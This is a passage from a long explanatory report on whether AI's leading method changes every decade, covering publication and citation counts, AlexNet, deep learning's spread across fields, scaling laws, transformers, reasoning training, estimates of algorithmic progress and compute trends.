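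None of the abstracts date from before 1993, so the first half of the list rests on the conventional history of the field. The abstracts from the 1990s and 2000s do not show one technique dominating and then giving way to the next. Hao's chart for those years follows neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines, evolutionary algorithms (which breed better solutions from the best of the previous batch) and Markov methods (which model step-by-step random change). Hao described "steady competition between all of these methods". The only clear takeover in the chart is by neural networks after 2012. Domingos also described the past more loosely than the list does, saying that ideas compete in every decade and that the community converges on one of them "once in a while".

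The AI section also doesn't represent AI research well. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) treated it as one of four core sections, alongside two for machine learning and one for neural and evolutionary computing, and found that its most typical topics lean towards symbolic methods. Counting only that section's papers therefore probably understates machine learning and may date its rise too late. Percentages for the 1990s are also based on few papers. In Klinger and colleagues' larger collection, 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012.

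Finally, the list's format partly explains why the leading method appears to change every decade. Because each decade gets one slot, the list shows a change at the end of every decade unless the same technique fills two slots in a row. A method that led from 1975 to 1995 would not fit neatly into these slots.

### Citations since 1935

For the decades before arXiv, the most useful count comes from Cardon and colleagues, who compared neural and symbolic research. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for terms typical of each tradition. They found 65,522 symbolic publications using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" (a programming language based on logic), and 106,278 neural ones using terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning". For each period from 1935 to 2005, they then compared how many publications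 from each tradition other researchers cited, adjusting for the growth of the database.

Neural research was ahead in the early years, symbolic research from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural research again from the mid-1990s. The lead changed twice in 70 years. That number is low partly because the searches included no terms for Bayesian networks or support vector machines, so neither could have taken the lead. Even so, the chart fits badly with Hao's list, because neural research overtook symbolic research in the decade that Hao gives to Bayesian networks and was still ahead halfway through the decade of the support vector machine. The citations came from every field of science, so users of neural networks and specialists in machine learning may have had different leading methods at the same time.

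In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Frank, Wang and colleagues used another database, Microsoft Academic Graph, to study which other fields AI papers have cited since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas recent ones cite mathematics and computer science most. They also found that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, and that industrial laboratories play a growing part in it. These changes do not identify a leading method, because a move from citing psychologists to citing mathematicians could accompany Bayesian networks, support vector machines or deep learning equally well. So although the data cover the decades missing from arXiv, they can't supply the missing half of Hao's list.

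Histories of neural networks divide the same period differently again. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) follows a standard textbook in describing three waves of research, one from the 1940s to the 1960s, one in the 1980s and 1990s, and one that began around 2006. Hao's article also mentions a brief peak for neural networks in the 1980s, but the list includes only knowledge-based systems for that decade.

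### Turnover since 2012

Several counts cover the years since deep learning took over. Klinger and colleagues started from 1.84 million arXiv papers in all subjects, posted up to August 2020. They picked out those about AI, used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary of the abstracts into more than 500 topics, and measured how diverse the topics were. One of their measures, the Rao–Stirling index, works like this:

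diversity = sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of one topic × share of the other × distance between them)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. The index would be zero if every paper were about the same topic, and it rises as research spreads more evenly over topics that are far apart. It rose strongly after 2012 and was flat from 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly research is spread was also flat from 2017. A third measure, which ignores how much research each topic attracts, levelled off earlier. The general pattern held when the team changed how it selected papers, the algorithm, and the number of papers per year.

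Measured diversity rose while deep learning was taking over, because a paper on deep learning for brain scans and a paper on deep learning for translation count as different topics. These measures can therefore rise even as the variety of methods shrinks. Klinger and colleagues' breakdown by type of topic is better evidence about methods. It shows topics associated with symbolic AI losing share and, from the mid-2010s, a slight decline in statistical techniques outside deep learning.

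Klinger and colleagues worry that this could lock AI into an inferior design. A method can keep its lead after a better one becomes possible if researchers, chip makers and investors have all committed to it. In samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure and attracted about twice as many citations on average. Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may be unproductive, for instance if academics stay with older techniques only because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones.

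Two counts from 2026 bring the record up to 2025. In the first, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences since 2017. The total rose from 5,438 papers in 2019 to 19,800 in 2025, so the loss of enthusiasm that Robitzki thought was under way did not happen. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025, about 19% of that year's papers. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise, went from 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

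Reinforcement learning, the subject of Hao's third trend, did not take over in the same way. Its share of all papers at the conferences rose from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025. The number of papers on it increased from about 138 to 1,202, but the conferences grew almost as fast. Reinforcement learning is also a way of training a system and often uses deep networks, so even a much larger rise would not have displaced them.

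Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to recognise such surges in advance. Their rule flags a topic if it is new, has recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, appears at three or more of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. The rule flagged 71 topics, of which 19 had at least tripled by 2025, and missed 11 others that tripled. Its 27% success rate was twice the 13.5% expected from picking topics at random. However, the test was fairly easy because total papers grew about 2.3-fold in those three years, so a topic could triple by raising its share of the field by only a third.

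For 2025, the rule identifies topics such as reasoning, AI agents, world models and state space models. State space models, the family that includes Mamba, process a sequence by updating a compact running summary. They would be a change within deep learning, and so far they are a small topic, with 42 papers in 2025, or 0.2% of the total. Khanbayov and Kurban's ten highest-rated candidates all concern deep networks. None of the five conferences specialises in symbolic AI, so their count could miss a revival there, but it should detect a rival method of machine learning. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, also reports growth in research on agents and on models that combine text with images or sound.

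The other recent count, *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026), covers science as a whole. It includes 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. Convolutional networks spread quickly from about 2015, levelled off, and lost share after 2021. Language models rose steeply from 2022, so this count also shows a shift from one kind of deep network to another.

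Older methods rarely disappear, and one that has lost the attention of AI researchers can still have more users than its successor. The most common technique in the collection is logistic regression, a classical statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It appears in 11% of the publications, compared with 7% for "neural network" and 4% for "deep learning", although its share has been falling since 2016. In the natural sciences, neural networks and support vector machines were both among the most used AI methods before the deep-learning era, and support vector machines remained common during it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024).

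### What 14 years without a change can show

No count up to 2025 shows a method outside deep learning taking the lead, and no such method had done so by December 2026, 14 years after the 2012 ImageNet contest. If the leading method changed strictly every ten years, deep learning would have been replaced by about 2022, so the strict version of the decade pattern has failed. Domingos's forecast covers the whole of the 2020s, which have three years left.

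A looser version of the pattern is harder to refute. Suppose that changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate. Hao's list has five changes in about 55 years, from the late 1950s to 2012, or one every 11 years. The number of changes in a given period then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is:

probability of no change = e^(−rate × years) = e^(−(5/55) × 14) ≈ 0.28

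The chance of 14 years without a change is therefore about 28%, which is unremarkable. Merging the list into the families in the table leaves three changes, from neural to symbolic, from symbolic to statistical, and from statistical back to neural. The average gap is then about 18 years, and the chance of 14 years without a change rises to about 47%. Researchers often reject a hypothesis only if it gives the observed result a probability below 5%. By that standard, deep learning would have to lead until about 2045 before they could reject the hypothesis that changes occur at random at the average rate based on five changes, or until about 2067 if the rate is based on three.

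This calculation treats the rate as known, although the estimate comes from a handful of events. A test that does not need the rate gives similar answers. If five changes had fallen at random over the 69 years from 1957 to 2026, the chance of all five falling in the first 55 years would be (55/69)⁵, or about 32%. For three changes, it would be about 51%.

The 14 years since 2012 without a change of method are modest evidence that deep learning is here to stay. Such a gap would be certain if changes had stopped for good in 2012, which makes it about 3.6 times as likely as under the old rate of five changes in 55 years. Someone who began with even odds between those two possibilities should now put about 78% on changes having stopped, or 68% if there were three earlier changes instead of five. If changes have only become half as frequent, the gap is about 1.9 times as likely as under the rate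 of five in 55 years. All these figures assume that a change was as likely in 1965 as in 2005, which is doubtful if earlier methods were replaced because they had stalled.

A larger uncertainty is what counts as a change of method. Hao's list counts the step from the symbolic approaches of the 1970s to the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, though both were symbolic AI. By that standard, the step from convolutional networks to large language models was surely a change too. It appeared in the counts around 2022, ten years after the ImageNet contest, so a ten-year cycle of changes this size would have been roughly on time. But that cycle would have predicted a new kind of deep network, which is no reason to expect deep learning itself to end. The end of deep learning would qualify if only changes between families of methods count, but the average gap is then 18 years, and deep learning has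 not yet lasted that long. Domingos's forecast is about a change between families, but its ten-year interval comes from counting smaller changes.

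## How did deep learning win, and how much has it changed since 2012?

The last change from one family of methods to another can be dated to 30 September 2012, when two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It won by a wide margin, and a year later most competitors were using similar networks. Other fields made the same change over the following decade. Deep learning itself has changed so much that a language model of 2026 has little in common with the 2012 network beyond its many layers and the way training adjusts them.

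### AlexNet

The contest gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and tested their programs on another 150,000. Each program named five likely categories for each photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, which classified features that people had designed. One common feature describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes.

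The Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo that still combined hand-designed features with linear classifiers, had 26.2%. AlexNet's result slightly overstates how well the network itself performed, because the entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error was 16.4%. A single network trained only on the contest's own images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

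*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 650,000 units, 60 million weights and eight trained layers. The first five layers are convolutional, and each unit in the last three takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The network received the raw colour values of an image's pixels and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky trained it at his parents' house on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so he put half of it on each. Training went through the images about 90 times and took five to six days.

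Backpropagation and convolutional layers dated from the 1980s. The more recent ingredients also had precedents:

| Ingredient | Precedent | Effect in the team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Units that pass positive totals through unchanged | Several groups, by 2011 | Training six times faster on a smaller set of images |
| Twice as many detectors, split over two cards | Cireşan's graphics-card networks | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
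| Damping a unit's output when its neighbours are very active | A similar method for image networks | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Letting the regions that summarise neighbouring outputs overlap | Regions without overlap | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images | Distorted handwritten digits | Less memorising, which allowed a larger network |
| Dropout, which randomly silences half the units in two layers at each training step | Hinton's group, earlier in 2012 | Less memorising, but twice as many training steps |

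The measured reductions in error from these techniques are small compared with a lead of almost 11 points. Their main value was making it practical to train such a large network. In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, the team writes that deep networks had always needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In an epilogue, they credit Fei-Fei Li's group, which paid online workers to label the ImageNet pictures, with supplying "the essential missing ingredient".

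Data can't be the whole explanation, though, since every team had the contest's images. The best hand-designed systems had almost stopped improving, and the 2012 runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner. Neural networks could use extra data and computation to reduce their error, while systems built on hand-designed features already included most of what their designers knew about images.

Computer vision researchers switched to deep learning quickly, even though a leading conference had recently rejected a paper from Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. However, the team that won the task of locating every object in a picture, from the University of Amsterdam, used an improved version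 of the older features and a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. In the main classification task, the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person has an error of about 5%, and the organisers retired the task in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

### The takeover, field by field

Deep learning overtook other AI methods over several years. It began to do so in speech recognition before AlexNet, while its lead in protein structure prediction became decisive only in 2020.

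| Field | Turning point | Leading method displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011–2012 | Gaussian mixture models, which describe each speech sound with overlapping bell curves |
| Translation | 2014–2016 | Phrase-based statistical translation, which assembles sentences from stored pairs of phrases |
| Go | 2015–2016 | Tree search that judges positions by playing out games semi-randomly |
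| Protein structure | 2018–2020 | Assembly from fragments of known structures, guided by an energy formula |
| Text analysis | 2013–2018 | Separate classifiers for each task, with hand-designed features |

In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft applied a deep network to recordings of telephone conversations and cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. The network replaced only the part of the older system that identified speech sounds. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which sounds follow which, still handled their order and timing. Google put a similar hybrid into Android phones in 2012, and systems that used a single network for the whole task came later.

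Translation changed more completely. In 2014, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google showed that one LSTM could convert a sentence into a list of numbers and a second could generate the translation from it. Two years later, Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a larger neural one. In side-by-side human ratings, the new system reduced translation errors by about 60% on average for several major language pairs.

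Go programs had already improved a great deal by searching a tree of possible moves and playing many quick games from each promising position. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, kept the tree search and added one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

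Every two years, teams take part in a blind test in which they predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in 2018, and its redesigned successor reached a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. Like many of its rivals, AlphaFold compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives to find parts that had changed together, a technique that predates deep learning.

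Methods for processing text changed twice. From about 2013, networks that learned numerical representations of words began to replace hand-designed features, and many researchers then built a separate LSTM for each task. In 2018 Google's BERT, a transformer first trained on unlabelled text, raised the best score on a standard collection of language tasks by 7.7 points to 80.5. Most of the systems it beat were also neural networks.

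Deep learning's victories were spread over about a decade, so 2012 was the year it became hard to ignore, while other methods still led in several fields. Lock-in may also have contributed to some of the later victories, since researchers by then shared the same software and chips. Combinations of decision trees remained hard to beat into the 2020s on tables of numbers and categories, such as customer records.

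### Scaling laws

AlexNet's designers expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve their results. Researchers later worked out how much improvement to expect in language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its error, or "loss", is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next). A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%.

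Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that this loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and training compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in 2022 that separates two causes of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training text. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models.

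Hoffmann's team published values for the constants, but in 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that these values fitted the team's own results poorly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model ten times the size of Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much text.

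| Model | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so Gopher and Chinchilla needed similar amounts of compute. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but has the lower predicted loss, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. With a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, since moving compute between model size and text would then no longer reduce it. The two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275 for Chinchilla, and 0.0175 and 0.0483 for Gopher. The formula implies that developers should increase model size and text at almost the same rate. Kaplan's team had mistakenly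 recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size.

The hypothetical model would need 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The avoidable part of its loss would be less than half of Chinchilla's, 0.069 instead of 0.157, but the typical probability it assigned to the right token would be only 15.2%, up from 13.9%.

A lower loss does not by itself show what a model can do, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with difficult reasoning. The formula predicts a loss gap of only 0.026 between Gopher and Chinchilla, but it does not predict their scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored about 68% and Gopher 60%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the step from compute to benchmark scores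 as a separate problem. It uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable on each of six benchmarks for a given amount of pre-training, and to check whether that limit changes as training methods improve.

E is not a ceiling on intelligence either. Its value depends on the text and on how a program divides that text into tokens, so losses measured on different collections of text are not comparable. A fitted curve is also reliable only near the range of the data used to fit it. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but mention cases where simple ones fail.

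### Transformers, pre-training and reasoning

Much of deep learning's progress since 2012 came from enlarging networks, but three developments have a claim to be shifts in their own right.

The transformer is a change within deep learning. An LSTM can't process the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth, whereas a transformer handles all the words of its training text in parallel. For each word, it calculates how well that word matches each of the others it may look at and turns the matches into weights:

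weight on word j = e^(match with word j) ÷ sum of e^(match) over all the words it may look at

The transformer builds a new representation of each word from a weighted average of information about the other words. Information from the beginning of a long passage can therefore directly inform the representation of a word at the end, and a graphics chip can do most of the calculations at once. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the design, reported a record score for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The transformer removed the LSTM's step-by-step memory, but it is still a network of many layers whose weights are trained by backpropagation.

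General pre-training also belongs in the middle category, though it changed the training objective more than the architecture. AlexNet learned from labels that people had attached to images, whereas in pre-training the next word of the text serves as the label. Two research groups used this approach with LSTMs in early 2018, so it did not depend on the transformer, but it proved much more powerful when combined with one. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Dhar counted this step as a new paradigm. It can't be a change of recipe in this report's sense, because it created the large language models that later recipes modify.

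Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a change of recipe. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. DeepSeek's procedure has the model write a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks them. Each answer then receives a score:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

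Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and the tokens in answers with negative scores less likely. One version of the model, R1-Zero, had no human-written examples of reasoning to copy. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training.

The recipe needed a good pre-trained model to start from. If a model never answers a problem correctly, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The basic idea of learning from rewards was decades old, but Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning for language models in general started to work once pre-trained models were good enough to earn some reward by themselves.

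Reasoning training changed the least machinery of the three, but its effect was large. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an August 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Ho and Berg estimated that the early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Reasoning models have since contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

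So deep learning has had at least two mid-sized changes since 2012, both between 2017 and 2020, and a major change of recipe in 2024. None of them replaced trained networks with many layers.

### How much came from better methods?

Researchers usually compare the gains from better methods with the gains from scale by estimating how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If a 2012 method needs 100 units of compute and a later one needs 10 for the same result, the later method has a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain". The measure works well for small efficiency improvements but less well for new abilities, which the old method might not reach with any amount of compute.

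In the best-known early estimate, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet accuracy halves every nine months, or falls 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a plausible range of four to 25 months for that halving time. Genewein and colleagues cite both studies for a rate of threefold a year, which is higher than either central estimate.

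In a larger study of language models, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with extra terms that let each weight and token become more useful over time. They concluded that better methods halved the compute needed for a given prediction error about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold over the period. Compute itself grew about 10-million-fold in the same data. Measured in factors of ten, better methods therefore supplied nearly 40% of the growth in effective compute, and scale supplied the rest.

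The study assumed that all developers were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, points out that models trained with more compute may also have used better techniques, which makes the effects of compute and technique hard to separate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho accepts that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than the study found, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

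Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total in these small models was 7.9-fold.

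The missing gain seemed to depend on scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how fast their avoidable error fell as compute grew. If it falls in proportion to C^−p for LSTMs and C^−q for transformers, where C is compute, then:

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Swapping the components invented since 2017 barely affected how quickly performance improved with compute.

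Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the better balance between model size and text that Hoffmann's team recommended for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the first two factors make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At very small scale, it was only about 20-fold.

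The remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 estimate may come from better data and other inventions that the team did not test. The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest LSTM had about 20 million weights and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. An earlier version of the results, which Epoch AI discussed, gave a total of over 20,000-fold at a compute budget about eight times higher, so the total is sensitive to the exact slope of the curves and the compute budget chosen.

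Because of such curves, measured progress can continue after invention stops. Gundlach and colleagues consider developers who keep enlarging the same "mixture of experts" transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Better text may matter more than better networks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of seven published model designs and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the 2025 design and text gained about 1.57-fold a year on the 2019 pair, or 15-fold in six years, well short of the 44-fold expected if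 the two gains multiplied. The oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so these numbers exclude the invention of the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room for more material of mixed quality, and that newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs stable.

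Scale was more important among the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper attributes 80–90% of the leading models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier in its data. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the same period. Methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers' models that reached a modest score, the smallest needed only a fiftieth of the compute used by the first. The paper calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out reinforcement learning, so the result is only weak evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

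| Estimate | Period | Target | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | To 2022 | Fixed ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction error on text | About 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction error, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6× |
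| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Recent years | General capability, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three popular estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but they measure different things. One concerns training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models. Each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

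Ho's tenfold guess is the outlier. It includes post-training, which most of the other estimates largely miss, and it counts better data as progress in software. Some of that data consists of larger models' answers, and researchers usually count only the compute of the smaller model trained on them, which makes the method look more efficient than it was. Ho also notes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, a model from the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs are not very different. But AI systems improved over the year before Ho's article without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mostly from scale.

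The sharpest disagreement is about how progress happens. Genewein and colleagues credit the accumulation of many small changes and give breakthroughs such as the transformer a minor role. Gundlach and colleagues find the reverse, at least for pre-training up to 2023. Their experiments are direct evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but their claim that it accounts for most of the total progress depends on the long extrapolation. Neither group gives much weight to data, which had the largest measured effect in Patel and Han's experiment.

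If advantages do grow with scale, a better architecture could be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new design might do worse than existing ones in a small experiment and better in a large one. A researcher with a modest budget could invent a successor to the transformer, test it, and reasonably conclude that it had failed.

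## Were the earlier shifts a symptom of slow progress?

Before 2012, neural networks were often like that overlooked successor. They did no better than their rivals at the sizes researchers could train, and nobody had enough computing power to train the larger networks that would have done better. If slow computers were the main reason AI kept changing its methods, the earlier changes are poor evidence that another one is coming.

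This slow-progress explanation has four steps:

1. Until about 2010, computers were weak and datasets small, so each method soon ran out of problems it could solve.
2. When a method stalled, researchers and their funders lost faith in it.
3. They moved to a rival that had not stalled yet, or to an older method that better computers had revived.
4. A method that keeps improving gives nobody a reason to leave, and deep learning has kept improving since 2012.

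Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms were useful in the past because they let progress continue after the old one could no longer turn extra scale into results efficiently. LLMs still can, so he sees no need to replace them yet. In an interview for Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the deep-learning researcher François Chollet likewise expected new directions to appear "when we've run out of steam with the current approach".

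The same history has at least three other explanations. The first is regular turnover, in which fashions, funding cycles or a new generation of researchers replace the leading method every decade or two, however well it is doing. The second is convergence, in which researchers spent AI's early decades looking for the right method and have now found it. The third is the lock-in that worried Klinger and colleagues, in which chips, software, careers and tests all favour deep learning.

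| Explanation | Before 2012 | After 2012 | What would bring the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Methods change when they stall | No change while deep learning keeps improving | A long stall |
| Regular turnover | Methods change at a steady rate | They go on changing at that rate | The passage of time |
| Convergence | Methods change until the field finds the right one | No change, even during a stall | Nothing |
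| Lock-in | Methods change easily, because little money depends on them | No change, even if a better method is possible | A rival good enough to justify new chips, software and skills |

### Training compute before and after 2010

The claim that early computers held AI back is the easiest part to check. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterward. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

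Compute grows about 50-fold per decade at the older rate and about 2 million-fold at the newer one. These estimates are uncertain because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, but there is a large gap even between the fastest plausible early rate (130-fold per decade) and the slowest plausible later rate (10,000-fold). A researcher who started in 1975 could therefore expect much less help from better computers than one who started in 2012.

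However, the acceleration was partly a result of deep learning's success. Compute grew much faster than Moore's law after 2010, so developers must have been buying more chips or running them for longer. They had a reason to, since larger networks gave better results. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump at the transition, and their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. The data therefore can't show whether abundant compute led to deep learning's success or resulted from it, though both are probably true.

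Faster growth could also have had the opposite effect. If every method works only over a limited range of scale, a field that runs through that range in five years instead of twenty should change methods more often. At one doubling every 21.3 months, the 55 years from 1957 to 2012 contain 31 doublings. Hao's list has five changes of leading method in that time, or about one every six doublings. The ten years from 2012 to 2022 contain 21 doublings at the newer rate. If changes arrived at random at the old rate per doubling, then:

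probability of no change = e^(−(5/31) × 21) ≈ 0.03

Deep learning has not obviously worn out despite its rapid growth, but this is only modest evidence against the idea that methods wear out after a certain amount of growth, because Hao's five changes include some within a family of methods. Counted the same way, there have been two changes since 2012, the transformer and general pre-training, which is not unusual when the old rate predicts 3.4. If only the three changes between families count, their rate implies about a 13% chance of seeing none since 2012.

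### A 1989 network, retrained in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read postcode digits, to see how much 33 years of hindsight could improve it. The original network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 digits and tested on another 2,007. The original dataset seems to be lost, so Karpathy made a substitute by shrinking digits from MNIST.

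| Version | Training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's group, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Copy with modern techniques | 7,291 | 32 | 1.6% |
| Copy with more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.7% |
| Copy with both | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

Karpathy added the modern techniques one after another. A new error measure let the network memorise its training digits perfectly but didn't help on the test, where it made 87 errors. A better rule for adjusting the weights reduced the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel in each direction, to give the network more variety, reduced them to 43. Dropout, together with the simpler units that pass positive totals through unchanged, reduced them to 32.

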